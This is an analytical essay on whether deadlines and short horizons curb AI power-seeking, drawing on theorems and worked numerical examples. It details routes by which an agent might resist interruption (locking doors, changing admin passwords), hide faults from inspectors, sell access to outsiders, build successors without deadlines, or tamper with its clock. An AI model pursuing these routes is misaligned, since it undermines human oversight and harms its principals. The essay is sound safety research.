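If an agent's goal ends on Friday, power it would gain on Saturday is worthless to it, but power it can gain on Monday and use all week may still be well worth having. The protection a deadline gives therefore depends on how quickly the agent can gain power and use it. The best-known theorems about power-seeking are of little help here, because they concern agents with no deadline.

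### What the power-seeking theorems prove

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) studies agents that act optimally in Markov decision processes. It defines the power of a state as the reward per step that an agent could obtain from that state on, averaged over many possible reward functions. If every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state has a power of 1/2, and an agent that can pick the better of two states and stay there has a power of 2/3.

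The theorems concern what is best for "most" reward functions. An action tends to be optimal in this sense if, however rewards are initially assigned to states, at least as many of the possible reshufflings of those rewards among the states favour the action as favour the alternative.

Some of the theorems hold at every discount factor. They show that agents tend to choose the option that leaves more futures open, but only if those futures include an exact copy of the futures under the other option, down to the timing. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that few environments meet this condition. Their results about shutdown apply much more widely, but assume an agent that maximises its long-run average reward, which corresponds to a discount factor of 1. Such an agent ignores how long it takes to reach a good state. Being switched off is a single state that it can never leave, while staying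 on usually leads to many other states, at least one of which is better under most reward functions.

Turner and colleagues also prove that a state's power changes smoothly with the discount factor. An action that gains power at a factor of 1 therefore also gains power at factors close enough to 1, but they leave open whether it is usually optimal at those factors. They conjecture, but do not prove, that agents with factors near 1 tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

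A small example illustrates why the discount factor matters. Suppose an agent can switch itself off or walk down a corridor, which takes a day, and then stay in whichever of nine rooms it likes best. The off state, the corridor and each room have a random daily reward between 0 and 1. The corridor's reward averages 0.5 and the best room's averages 0.9. If the agent counts T days, the chance that staying on is better is

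(0.5 + 0.9(T − 1))/T

With discounting, the chance is 0.5(1 − γ) + 0.9γ.

| Discount factor | Deadline with the same effect | Chance that staying on is better |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 day | 50% |
| 0.5 | 2 days | 70% |
| 0.9 | 10 days | 86% |
| 0.99 | 100 days | 89.6% |
| 1 (average reward) | None | 90% |

An agent that counts only one day has no general tendency to stay on, because it never gets to use the rooms. If the corridor took ten days to cross, an agent with a ten-day deadline would also have no such tendency. The chance would reach 86% only with a deadline of 100 days.

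The average-reward theorems give no reason to expect an agent with a time-bounded goal to resist shutdown. Its rewards stop at the deadline, so every policy has an average reward of zero over an endless future. But this doesn't show the agent is safe, since it maximises its total reward before the deadline, and power may well increase that total.

### Power without a discount factor

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, does not use discounting. An agent moves through a finite tree of choices and chance events until it reaches a final outcome, and it may value the outcomes in any way. Its power at any point is the range of probabilities it can give to the outcomes. In this model, if one option keeps open everything that another does and more, an agent with a randomly generated goal is more likely to take it. If the option extends the agent's range in every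 direction, as extra money might, the agent is practically certain to take it.

These results also apply to an agent with a deadline if we define an outcome as everything that happens before the deadline. For example, a login to a computing cluster expands what the agent can bring about only if it arrives in time. So a deadline changes what counts as power, but the agent still tends to prefer having more power.

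Tarsney's conclusions are modest because many options can't be ranked by power. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one of them and leaves the other three equally likely. The other lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2 and leaves 1/6 for each of the others. An agent that would be content with every outcome but one should choose the first option, which gives it a success probability of 1 instead of 5/6. An agent that would be content with only one outcome should choose the second, which gives it a success probability of 1/2 instead of 1/3. Since the better option depends on the goal, an observer who doesn't know the goal can't predict the choice.

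The theory is most informative about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, since the ability to bring about almost any outcome is useful for almost any goal. Tarsney expects the theory to predict relatively little where many agents compete and seeking power is risky. It should also predict less about an agent with a short deadline, such as an afternoon, since few agents could gain near-absolute power in that time.

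### Why an agent might leave useful power alone

Power can be useful to an agent even when pursuing it would sacrifice too much else that the agent values. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) notes that money would help with many of Thorstad's own goals, but this is no reason to expect Thorstad to rob a bank, because Thorstad also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. An argument that power-seeking will lead to catastrophe has to show that agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Thorstad argues that neither the theorems of Turner and colleagues nor the usual informal arguments show this.

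One of Thorstad's objections is that the theorems are about avoiding shutdown, which falls short of seizing control of the world. This seems right, and Turner and colleagues themselves call the remaining step a "conjecture". Tarsney fills part of the gap by arguing that all-purpose resources such as money, energy and computing power tend to widen an agent's range of outcomes, but admits that this involves a lot of idealisation.

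Thorstad also doubts that the threat would last once designers knew about it, because they could replace the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless internal states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. In the corridor example, a Dreamland of 90 states would contain the best of the 99 final states about 91% of the time. If counting states predicts behaviour, most agents would choose Dreamland, and designers would have an easy fix. A clever agent might instead regard all those states as much the same, in which case the number of states is a poor guide to behaviour.

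This is a strong objection to counting states, but Tarsney's argument about survival doesn't depend on counting. An agent that stays on can usually get the same result as shutdown by doing nothing, so staying on keeps that result available and adds others. The argument still needs some idealisation, because a running agent uses electricity and may provoke people even when it does nothing.

Thorstad's remaining objection is that an agent acts on its own values, so what it would do with reshuffled values is irrelevant. A person who would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her has those values partly because of upbringing, not merely by luck, and training may similarly shape an AI system's values. Tarsney accepts that real AI systems needn't have anything like random goals, and uses randomness only to represent ignorance about those goals. Tarsney is right that even a 50% chance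 of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about, but the theorems don't establish that the chance is 50%.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith frames an agent's choice to seize power as depending on how good its best alternative is, how much it values what it would gain, how much it dislikes the steps needed to get there, and how bad failure would be. If success were easy and almost certain, a slight preference for having the power could be enough. Otherwise the choice depends on the details, including any deadline in the agent's goal. The effect of a deadline is easy to calculate if we know the goal.

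### When gaining power pays off in time

Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 a day and has T days left. It can instead spend d days gaining power, during which it earns nothing. The attempt succeeds with probability p and multiplies the daily reward by m for the remaining T − d days. If it fails, the agent earns nothing more, perhaps because its principal switches it off. Gaining power is worthwhile when

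pm(T − d) > T

If pm is greater than 1, this is the same as

T > pmd/(pm − 1)

If pm is 1 or less, the attempt never pays, however long the agent has.

| Reward multiplied by | Chance of success | Days needed if power takes 10 days | Days needed if power takes 1 day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | more than 15 | more than 1.5 |
| 3 | 50% | more than 30 | more than 3 |
| 3 | 33⅓% | never pays | never pays |
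| 100 | 10% | more than 11.1 | more than 1.1 |
| 1.1 | 100% | more than 110 | more than 11 |

A two-week deadline removes the reason to triple the reward if doing so takes ten days, but not if it takes one day. A deadline removes the reason to seek power for every m and p only if it is no longer than d, because the agent then has no time left to use the power. With a deadline only slightly longer than d, even an attempt that is unlikely to succeed can be worthwhile if the gain is large enough, as the fourth row shows.

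Carlsmith makes the same point without the algebra. An agent seeks power for the sake of its goals only if it cares about consequences over a period long enough to gain the power and use it. An agent with ten minutes to finish a coding task may have no time to hack into extra computers, however useful they would be. Carlsmith expects the most worrying forms of power-seeking to need a fair amount of patience, and thinks that many of the tasks people want from AI are too short to encourage them. But people also want help with long tasks, such as growing a company over five years, and a deadline that allows enough time for such a task may also leave time to gain power.

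The value of d also depends on the agent. A system that writes code faster, or can divide the work among copies of itself, needs less time for the same result. If d falls from ten days to one, a two-week deadline that used to remove the incentive no longer does. Developers would need to reassess the deadline for each more capable system, and they may have no reliable way to estimate d before they see what it can do.

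Two assumptions in the formula may make the deadline look more protective than it is. The first is that failure ends the agent's earnings. If a failed attempt only wastes ten days, and the agent then goes back to earning 1 a day, the threshold for m = 3 and p = 0.5 falls from 30 days to 20. The second is that the agent gives up reward while it gains power. Suppose a report is due in 30 days and takes five to write. The agent expects a 95% chance that the client will accept it, and could raise this to 97% by spending ten days getting access to the client's private files. Those ten days would otherwise be idle, so the agent gives up no reward by using them, and even a small improvement makes the access worth getting. A tight deadline gives more protection than a generous one here because it leaves less idle time, even if both are too short for a larger scheme.

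Discounting protects against power-seeking less than a deadline of similar length does. A discounting agent gains from the same investment when pmγᵈ > 1. With m = 3, d = 10 and certain success, this holds for any γ above about 0.896, which corresponds to an effective horizon of only 9.6 days. An agent with an effective horizon just under ten days can therefore find a ten-day investment worthwhile, whereas an agent with a ten-day deadline never would. If the power took one day to gain, any γ above 1/3 would be enough. Power-seeking doesn't always require a discount factor near 1, only one that leaves enough weight on rewards d days away.

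### Behaviour long before the deadline, and just before it

A deadline a year away may not change what an agent does this month. Suppose an agent earns 1 unit of reward a day and can triple its daily reward up to three times. Each tripling takes ten days, during which the agent earns nothing, and always succeeds. With 365 days left, its best plan is to spend the first 30 days gaining power and the other 335 earning 27 a day, for a total of 9,045. Working from the start would earn 365. An agent with no deadline that wanted the highest average reward could begin the same way. If there were no limit on the number of triplings, an optimal plan for the agent with the deadline would be to spend the first 350 days gaining power and the last 15 using it.

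This resembles the turnpike results, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on their conditions, only on an investment that recovers the resources put into it well before the deadline. Someone who tested the agent in its first month would learn little about whether its goal had a deadline.

Near the deadline, the agent has reason to use up whatever power it can, just as a truncated plan runs down its stocks. But it can't use up every kind of power. An agent that has changed the administrator passwords to keep people from interrupting its work doesn't benefit from changing them back, and it has a reason not to if that would take time it could spend on the task.

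The deadline does remove the agent's reason to defend those passwords afterwards. A principal who wants to recover control should then face less resistance than an agent with an endless goal would put up, unless the agent has traded the control away or left a successor in charge. But the principal still has to take control back, and some losses, such as deleted backups, may be permanent.

### A shutdown timer

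A time-bounded goal leaves an agent indifferent to whether it keeps running after the deadline. A designer can give it a reason to stop by adding a large penalty for still being on. Suppose the reward per step lies between a and b for T steps. After that, the agent receives 0 if it is off and loses C × T × (b − a) if it is on, where C is greater than 1.

An optimal agent will then shut down with a probability of at least 1 − 1/C, if some policy shuts it down for certain. To see why, let q be the probability that the agent stays on. Its expected total can't exceed

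Tb − qCT(b − a)

If q were greater than 1/C, this would be less than Tb − T(b − a), which equals Ta. But a policy that is certain to shut down would do better, because it earns at least a on each of the T steps, or at least Ta in total. So no optimal policy has q above 1/C. For a ten-step task with rewards between 0 and 1, setting C to 100 makes the penalty 1,000, and an optimal agent stays on with probability at most 1%.

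The deadline avoids a well-known difficulty with stop buttons. An agent has reason to block the button or to provoke someone into pressing it, depending on which outcome is better for the agent. The deadline arrives whatever the agent does, so the agent has no human decision to manipulate.

However, the proof depends heavily on the assumption that certain shutdown is possible. Suppose that even the most careful policy leaves the agent on with a probability of 0.1%. The proof then guarantees only that q is at most 1/C + 0.1%, so a larger C can't push the limit below 0.1%. A larger C also increases the expected penalty from that remaining risk. With C at 100, the expected penalty is 1 unit, which equals the maximum reward for one step. With C at 10,000, it is 100 units, ten times the maximum reward for the whole task. The agent would then abandon the task to make its shutdown more reliable,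 and it would have a reason to seek control over the building's power supply if that would help.

A deadline does not make an agent accept being switched off early. Imagine a robot that folds laundry and values only the folding it does in the next ten minutes. If taking over the world would take at least a day, the robot has no reason to begin. But suppose it could prevent interruption by spending two minutes locking the door, leaving eight minutes for folding. If it would otherwise have a probability q of being switched off at the very start, it expects 10(1 − q) minutes of folding without the lock, so it should lock the door when q is above 20%. If the interruption were equally likely to come at any moment in the ten minutes, including while the robot is locking the door, the threshold would be about 59%.

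If a robot never expects to finish and has a discount factor of 0.9999 per minute, it should spend the two minutes on the lock when the risk of immediate shutdown is above 0.02%. The robot with a deadline accepts a risk a thousand times as large before it tries to protect itself, and it has no use for protection that takes longer than ten minutes to arrange. These differences are probably the best argument for deadlines.

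### A short window that keeps moving

Holtman's short-time-horizon agent looks N steps ahead at every step but can go on acting forever. Holtman sees two benefits besides easier oversight. If the designer gets the reward wrong for events in the far future, the mistake has no immediate effect on safety. And if humans ended up in an all-out fight with the agent, they could exploit its short-sightedness.

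With a moving seven-day planning window, this agent never makes the ten-day investment that would triple its reward, no matter how long it runs, whereas an agent with a fixed deadline a year away makes it on the first day. The moving window is therefore safer when gaining power takes one long effort.

Power can also build up in small steps that each increase the reward the agent can earn within the window. Suppose the daily reward starts at 1 and each day spent gaining power raises it by 20%. Over seven days, working from the start earns 7, while gaining power on the first day and then working earns 6 × 1.2 = 7.2. So the agent spends the first day gaining power, and the next day it looks seven days ahead again and makes the same choice. After 30 days it could earn 237 times its original daily reward, but it has not yet earned anything. With a fixed deadline seven days away, the agent would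 spend one or two days gaining power and then start working.

An agent with an N-day window keeps building power if each day spent on this raises its reward by a fraction greater than 1/(N − 1), which is about 17% for a seven-day window and 3.3% for a 31-day window. The window sets the lowest rate of return the agent will accept, but it doesn't limit how much power the agent ends up with.

Some power is easier to accumulate because the agent gives up nothing to get it. For example, an office assistant might ask for access to a database because this will save it an hour today. The request makes sense even if the assistant plans only one day ahead. After a year of similar requests, it may have access to most of the company's systems without ever having planned to get it.

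Holtman describes other safeguards that a designer could combine with the short window. One stops the agent after a fixed running time, which would limit how long its power can grow. Another stops the agent when its estimate of the reward it can achieve rises above a set level. Holtman intends this to protect against a sudden increase in power or intelligence, but a gradual increase would eventually trigger it too, if the estimate is accurate and the safeguard still works. Holtman warns that an agent might damage a safeguard by accident or for an unrelated reason, and recommends several independent layers of protection.

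### Reasons to influence people

Influence over people is a form of power, and it can help an agent whose reward depends on their approval. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) find that shortening an agent's horizon can remove some of its reasons to change what people want and create others.

A shorter horizon rules out influence that takes too long to carry out. It can also leave the agent enough time to influence someone but too little time afterwards for the gains to outweigh the losses. In one example, a recommender system can turn a user, Bob, into a conspiracy theorist. Bob dislikes the first conspiracy video, which gives the system a reward of −100. The video changes his tastes, and each later one gives a reward of 100. The total reward is −100 after one step, 0 after two and 100 after three, and influencing Bob becomes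 the best policy once the horizon is longer than two steps.

Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for a simple class of problems in which the agent can permanently change a person's preferences. If the change raises the long-run average reward, making it is optimal whenever the horizon is long enough. For instance, if the change subtracts 100 from the reward at the start and raises the daily reward from 4 to 5, it increases the total reward over any period longer than 100 days.

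By contrast, a longer horizon can discourage clickbait. Suppose an honest headline gets two clicks a day, while a misleading one gets three today but only one on each later day because the reader trusts the system less. A system that plans for one day would choose the misleading headline, but one that plans for three days would choose honesty, which gets six clicks in total rather than five. Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

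These are theorems and invented cases, so they don't show how common each effect is in deployed systems. But the clickbait problem is easy to recognise as an end effect, since the agent ignores a bad consequence that comes after its horizon. The same can happen with other kinds of power, because punishment deters an agent only if the agent still cares about its reward when the punishment arrives.

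Suppose an agent that earns 1 a day could steal 3 from its principal, who would find out ten days later and dismiss it. With T days left, the agent would lose T − 10 in earnings, or nothing if T is ten or less, so it gains from stealing when fewer than 13 days remain. An agent with a fixed deadline eventually reaches that point. If the agent instead plans over a moving 14-day window, it never steals, because it always expects to lose 4 in earnings. It also turns down the ten-day investment in power, which would earn 3 a day for the remaining four days of the window, or 12 in total, compared with 14 from ordinary work.

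That 14-day window works only because the theft is small. If the agent could steal 6, only a window longer than 16 days would keep it honest, but any window longer than 15 days makes the ten-day investment worthwhile.

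## How can a time-bounded agent affect the world after its deadline?

An agent's actions can affect the world after its deadline because the deadline only limits which consequences the agent counts. For example, an agent near its deadline may steal because the punishment would come too late to affect its score, but the principal's loss lasts beyond the deadline. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, a theoretical paper on agents with limited computing resources, points out that a deadline may look like part of the environment when it is mainly a constraint on the utility function, the rule that scores outcomes.

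Suppose an agent values exactly what its designers intended until 5 p.m. on Friday, and nothing afterwards. Its work can still have lasting effects, some of which require no unusual ability.

### Harm that arrives after the deadline

Suppose an agent manages the construction of an office block, and its score is the money left in the budget when the building passes inspection on day 90. Sound foundations cost $500,000. Cheaper ones cost $400,000 and would pass the inspection, but would crack after five years and cost the owner $3 million to repair. The agent chooses the cheaper foundations and saves $100,000. It would do the same if the building were going to collapse after day 90 with people inside, because nothing that happens after that day affects its score. A contractor whose contract is about to end has a similar incentive but may also worry about its reputation or a lawsuit, whereas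 this agent has no later income to lose.

A time-bounded agent can affect the world after its deadline without any extra power if a harmful option is slightly easier than the harmless one and an inspector can't tell them apart. If the two options are equally easy, the agent is indifferent and may pick the harmful one by chance.

*Task (AI goal)*, an entry in the online AI alignment reference Arbital, discusses a case based on Disney's "The Sorcerer's Apprentice". Mickey Mouse orders an enchanted broomstick to fill a cauldron before 1 p.m. The broomstick scores 1 if the cauldron is at least 90% full and 0 otherwise. It can never be certain that it has succeeded, because its cameras or memory may be faulty. If another bucket raises the chance of success from 99.90% to 99.91%, the broomstick pours it, and it has reason to keep pouring until the deadline, by which time the workshop is flooded.

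Arbital suggests a broomstick that accepts any plan with an expected score of at least 0.95, carries it out and then stops. This broomstick has no reason to keep adding effort endlessly. But Arbital notes that a plan that floods the workshop, or even destroys the world after 1 p.m., could still meet that threshold.

The principal can instead include predicted later harm in the agent's score. Suppose a surveyor examines the foundations on day 90, and the principal deducts $3 million if the surveyor finds the fault. Cheap foundations save $100,000, so the agent will build soundly if the chance of discovery is above 1 in 30. But if the agent can lower that chance from 50% to 1% by spending $20,000 to hide the fault, the expected deduction falls to $30,000. The total expected cost is then $50,000, which is still less than the saving. The remedy is limited by how well the surveyor can foresee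 harm, and it gives the agent a reason to deceive the surveyor.

Google DeepMind's *MONA* (2025) proposes a training method based on a similar idea, combining short-sighted optimisation with a far-sighted reward. The principal could also require the foundations to meet a certain standard on day 90, but someone would still have to check them.

### Selling power to someone with a longer horizon

An agent whose goal ends on Friday has no use for a password on Saturday, but someone else might. Suppose the agent controls access to a company's servers, which an outsider values at 10,000. Handing over the password takes a minute that the agent would otherwise spend on work worth 1, and doesn't affect the rest of its task. The agent therefore gains from any payment that is worth more than 1 to its task and arrives before the deadline. An agent with an endless goal would refuse any payment worth less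 than 5,000 if it could gain that much by using the access.

A deadline makes an agent less inclined to hoard power but more inclined to trade it away for little in return. This is the familiar end effect in which an agent runs down its stocks as the deadline approaches, and here the stock is access.

Trade can also give an agent a reason to create power it will never use. The laundry-folding robot, whose goal lasts ten minutes, might set up another AI system to gather resources for years and promise those resources to someone who will help with the folding now. *Non-myopia stories*, a collection of arguments about how short-term AI systems might come to pursue longer-term aims, gives a less extreme example. An agent is rewarded only for the stamps it collects today. Someone offers it stamps now in exchange for guaranteed payment tomorrow, so the agent arranges to have the money ready.

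The buyer has to trust the agent to deliver, but the agent has no reason to keep a promise after its deadline. A sensible buyer will therefore pay only for something the agent can hand over or make irreversible before the deadline, such as a password, a signed contract or a running program, and not for its loyalty afterwards.

Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) makes a related argument about AI systems that mainly want to do well in training and evaluations. Small rewards would satisfy many of these systems, so a person or a more ambitious AI system could promise them rewards for help in taking power. Their selfishness also offers some protection, because a system that wants only its own reward would readily report another system's misconduct if it were rewarded for doing so.

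A principal could try to use this selfishness to prevent bribery by paying the agent to report offers. If an outsider offers the agent 2 for a password and the principal pays 5 for each reported offer, the agent gains more by reporting the offer than by accepting it. But an outsider who expects to gain 10,000 can afford to offer much more than 5, and the agent might start inviting offers to report them.

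Redwood Research considers it plausible, though quite uncertain, that some systems would respond to rewards from whoever eventually holds power. A strict deadline should make this less likely, because a reward that arrives after the deadline is worth nothing to the agent.

As defenders of deadlines can point out, the temptation comes from the other party, and an agent with an endless goal might take bribes too. But an agent with a deadline will accept a smaller bribe, so it matters more to limit whom it can deal with and what it can hand over.

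The principal often has a longer horizon than the agent. Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) describes how people could use a short-term AI system to pursue a long-term goal by rewarding each step they judge useful. This works if they can recognise good long-term work, even if they couldn't produce it themselves. It seems to Carlsmith quite a bit safer than building an AI system with a long-term goal of its own, but he agrees that someone could fairly easily turn the short-term system into a dangerous long-term optimiser.

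### A chain of short-lived agents

Long-term power-seeking could arise even if none of the parties had a long-term goal. Suppose a company starts a new agent every five days, and each runs for ten days. Access to a certain database takes 12 hours of work to gain and then saves whichever agent has it one hour a day. A single agent would save at most ten hours, so it wouldn't seek access.

But after five days the first agent can trade the access to the second, which has ten days left and would do up to ten hours of work on the first agent's task in exchange. The first agent then saves five hours and gets up to ten hours of help, so gaining access is worthwhile. If the second agent expects to trade the access to a third, it can offer up to 15 hours of work.

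A chain of n agents covers 5(n + 1) days, and the first agent can gain up to 5(n + 1) hours. In this example, the chain behaves like a single agent whose horizon is as long as the whole chain. Twenty agents could justify a project that takes 100 hours, although none of them values anything more than ten days away.

The agents would have to find one another, agree on terms and pass on something that keeps its value. The company could make this harder by leaving a gap between agents, starting each one in a clean workspace and having a person review anything it inherits. If the agents don't overlap, Tuesday's agent can't give Monday's agent anything in return, because Monday's goal has already ended.

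Some theories of rational choice allow cooperation even across a gap. In *Non-myopia stories*, today's stamp collector might reason that yesterday's was similar and probably made the same choice. Leaving stamps for tomorrow's collector would then be evidence that yesterday's collector left some for today. Suppose giving up 1 stamp today provides 3 tomorrow. Under evidential decision theory, which favours the action that would be the best news, the agent should give up the stamp if doing so raises by more than a third the probability that yesterday's collector did the same. Under causal decision theory, which counts only what an action brings about, the agent should keep the stamp.

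Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, raises the possibility that AI systems wanting to be shut down might first help similar systems shut down too. *Open Problems with Myopia* considers an agent that defers to earlier versions of itself because it concludes that this makes its own existence more likely.

Cooperation of this kind seems fragile. Once a stamp collector has counted the stamps left for it, its own choice gives it no further evidence about what happened yesterday. Training also tends to select against such cooperation when it lowers short-term reward, as *Non-myopia stories* notes, although this selection stops when training ends.

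A principal can also use a chain deliberately. Redwood Research suggests linking short-term forecasts to estimate a long-term outcome. For example, to estimate the office block's repair bill in five years, the owner could pay each year's forecaster for predicting the next year's forecast, and pay the last forecaster for predicting the actual bill. No forecaster has to care about anything more than a year away, but if each forecast is right on average, the first is an unbiased estimate of the bill. Redwood Research warns that this could make AI systems more responsive to long-term manipulation by outsiders.

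### Successors without a deadline

Suppose an agent has until Friday to sort 10,000 legal documents and builds a second AI system to help. The agent tells the helper to keep the documents in order as efficiently as possible. It has no reason to add an end date, because it doesn't care what the helper does after Friday. If the helper is capable enough, its endless goal may give it reasons to gain power, even though the original agent never had such reasons.

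Here the agent is indifferent to what happens later, whereas a buyer would give it a reason to build something lasting. It may even have a reason to limit the helper's goal. A helper with years ahead of it might spend its first ten days acquiring computing power and sort no documents before Friday. An agent that foresaw this would want a helper that gives enough weight to the coming week. But the helper wouldn't need a deadline, because one that discounted the future heavily could do the job just as well and then keep running.

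The shutdown timer's penalty for staying on after the deadline doesn't automatically solve this, because the agent can switch itself off and leave its helper on. The designer could define "off" to include every system the agent has built, which would give the agent a reason to shut down its helpers too. The designer would then have to decide what counts. A copy of the agent clearly does, but it is less clear whether a scheduled script does, or an employee whom the agent has persuaded to continue its work.

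### Doubt about the time

Suppose an agent's deadline is five o'clock on Friday and its clock shows one minute past. The agent thinks there is a 1% chance that the clock is fast and an hour remains, in which it could earn 10 units. If the deadline has passed, nothing it does can affect its score. Continuing therefore has an expected value of 0.1 units and stopping has a value of 0, so the agent continues. It would continue however small the chance, provided that acting carries no penalty.

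A time-bounded agent that thinks it might have an hour left will act as though it were certain of this, because its choice matters to it only in that case. By the same logic, an agent that thought time travel was barely possible might spend the period after its deadline trying to go back and improve its score.

The shutdown timer gives the agent a reason to stop by penalizing it for still being on after the deadline. If the penalty is 1,000 and the agent can earn at most 1 more unit, it should continue only if it is more than 99.9% sure that the deadline hasn't passed. It will therefore tend to stop slightly early. Several independent clocks would make it more certain of the time and let it work closer to the deadline.

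Carlsmith notes that an AI system might also manipulate how time is measured, for example by stopping and restarting its internal clock. This is a danger if the goal depends on the clock's reading. An agent that earns reward until its clock reads 5:00 could stop the clock at 4:59 and keep earning reward.

If an agent's goal depends on the real time, freezing its clock doesn't extend the period that counts. A frozen clock would also lead the agent to stay on past the real deadline and incur the penalty, so an agent with a shutdown timer has a reason to keep its clock accurate. This argument holds if the designer has made the goal depend on the real time, which may be difficult when the agent learns about time only through clocks.

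### Insurance against failed shutdown

An agent with a shutdown timer can't be certain that it will switch off. If shutdown fails with probability e and failure carries a penalty of K, removing this risk is worth eK to the agent. A large enough penalty can therefore give the agent a reason to take precautions that outlast it. For example, it might build a guard program that checks at the deadline whether the agent is off and cuts the power if it isn't. The agent has no reason to make the guard stop afterwards.

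Suppose building the guard means giving up 2 units and lowers the chance of failure from 0.1% to 0.01%. The guard is then worth building if 0.0009K is greater than 2, which means K is above about 2,222.

A moderate penalty can keep the agent from building the guard, but it also raises the upper limit on the chance that the agent stays on. In the earlier ten-step task, setting the timer's multiplier C to 1,000 makes K equal to 10,000, so the agent builds the guard. With C at 100, K is only 1,000 and the agent doesn't build it, but the limit rises from 0.2% to 1.1%.

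A moderate penalty is enough only if the agent must give something up to take precautions. An agent that finishes its work on Wednesday has two idle days to build the guard, so it would do so even for a gain of 0.9 units. The designer could make the agent stop once its result is good enough, or have it choose the plan that uses the least energy when several plans score almost equally well.

Making shutdown more reliable also helps. Conitzer discusses giving an AI system the primary goal of being shut down, as a failsafe in case it proves more capable than its designers expected. Such a system might gather resources or build other AI systems to make sure it is shut down. The proposal therefore includes an extremely simple, fast and reliable off button, and a goal of shutting down quickly without influencing the world much. If the button failed only once in a million attempts, and the penalty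 for failing to shut down were 1,000 units, the system would gain just 0.001 units by eliminating the remaining risk.

Conitzer acknowledges that such a goal is hard to specify precisely. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) likewise warns that an agent that seeks its own end is itself a safety risk, and that designing a relatively safe way for it to self-destruct is a significant challenge.

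If the penalty applied forever, the agent would also have a reason to stop people from switching it back on, perhaps by destroying its hardware. The designer can avoid this by penalising only the first step after the deadline. The agent then has no reason to control what happens later, although a guard built for that first step may keep running.

### Copying people who plan ahead

A time-bounded agent can affect the world after its deadline by imitating someone who has long-term plans. Suppose that until Friday an agent's score depends on how closely its decisions match those of a company's founder. The founder would spend a fifth of the company's revenue on research that pays off in five years, and would buy a rival to gain control of the market. The agent therefore does both, although an agent that wanted as much cash as possible on Friday would do neither. *Non-myopia stories* gives the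 example of asking a powerful language model how Elon Musk would run a business, which could lead the model to simulate Musk's long-term aims.

Copying a person has lasting effects only if the agent's decisions are carried out, and it leads to power-seeking only if that person would seek power in the same situation. The principal could choose a less ambitious person to copy, or ask for a written prediction of the founder's decisions and choose which ones to carry out. A close copy should also reproduce the founder's scruples, which an agent that maximised cash would lack. Copying is attractive because the founder's concern for later years keeps the agent from running the company down by Friday, but that concern also gives the founder reasons to gain and keep control.

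## Does training on short episodes produce an agent with short-term goals?

An operations researcher sets a model's planning horizon directly, for example at 20 years. Holtman's short-sighted agent similarly plans N steps ahead because N is part of the formula that picks its actions. Developers of language models have no such setting for a model's goals. They choose how long each episode lasts and what earns reward, and training adjusts billions of numbers to increase reward. Any goals the model ends up with are a by-product of this training. A model trained on ten-minute tasks might value only what happens in those ten minutes, or it might value something longer-lasting that also leads to good ten-minute results.

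### The span that training enforces

People usually call any natural unit of training an episode, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user. Carlsmith calls this the intuitive episode. The incentivized episode is the span over which training penalises a model for ignoring the consequences of its actions. If training runs from January to July, the incentivized episode can't be longer than six months, because nothing that happens after July can affect the model's updates. It may be much shorter, depending on the training algorithm.

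An agent's goals don't always have the same time horizon as its training episodes. A language model learns by predicting the next token, so each token could be considered an episode. But in the usual design, the model can reuse the computation it does at one token when it predicts later ones, so training also rewards it for preparing for those later predictions.

Carlsmith also describes an agent that can either take 1 unit of reward each day or give 10 to the next day's agent. Standard policy-gradient methods, which make an action more likely when it earns more than expected, should teach the agent to take, even though always giving would bring in 10 a day. Today's agent always gets 1 more by taking than by giving. It gets 11 rather than 10 if yesterday's agent gave, and 1 rather than 0 if yesterday's agent took. The update doesn't credit yesterday's choice to give for the 10 it added to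 today's reward.

Carlsmith is not entirely sure of this. An agent that expected a reward of 5 and received 10 will become more likely to repeat whatever it just did, which may have been giving. On average, this effect should favour neither choice, unless an agent that gives today is more likely to have followed one that gave yesterday. That can happen because both days' agents come from the same training run.

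### Short-sighted learners that cooperate with their future selves

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested a similar case, in which an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

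Defecting raises an agent's reward by 0.5 in the current round but lowers it by 1 in the next. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 a round, and one that always defects averages −0.5. With a discount factor of 0, the learners should have ignored the next round and defected. Those trained with a plain policy-gradient method almost always defected.

The result changed when the researchers added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best. Many learners then cooperated, especially when the population was large and the copying frequent. A learner that has been cooperating enters the scored round in a better position, so it can be selected for copying even though its own learning rule doesn't count future rewards. Krueger and colleagues call this a hidden incentive, meaning one that was already present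 but that the original algorithm didn't respond to.

Cooperation also appeared with Q-learning, which involves no copying. The agent keeps a running average of what each move has earned and usually picks the move with the higher average, but makes a random move a tenth of the time. While it favours cooperating, its previous move was usually cooperative too, so cooperating earns about −0.05 on average. While it favours defecting, defecting earns about −0.45. Cooperation can therefore have the higher average, although defecting would have earned more in every round. An occasional defection while the agent favours cooperating earns about 0.45, which raises the average for defecting. Once that average catches up, the agent switches to defecting, earns less, and soon returns to cooperating.

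In 10 of 30 runs, the Q-learning agent cooperated most of the time, and the pattern persisted in much longer runs. But this happened only when the agent started in the cooperative state with an invented bad memory of defecting. Without that start, it always learned to defect.

These learners were extremely simple. In the population experiments, a learner's entire policy was one number, its probability of defecting, which can't represent a goal about the future. The experiments therefore show that training pressure can act across episodes even when the discount factor should prevent it, but not that a system can acquire a long-term goal this way.

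As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues tried rotating the learners through copies of the environment, so that a learner that cooperates benefits whichever learner comes next. This stopped the Q-learning agents from mostly cooperating and brought the population-trained learners close to their original behaviour. (With ten learners and copying after every step, they still cooperated up to 20% of the time.)

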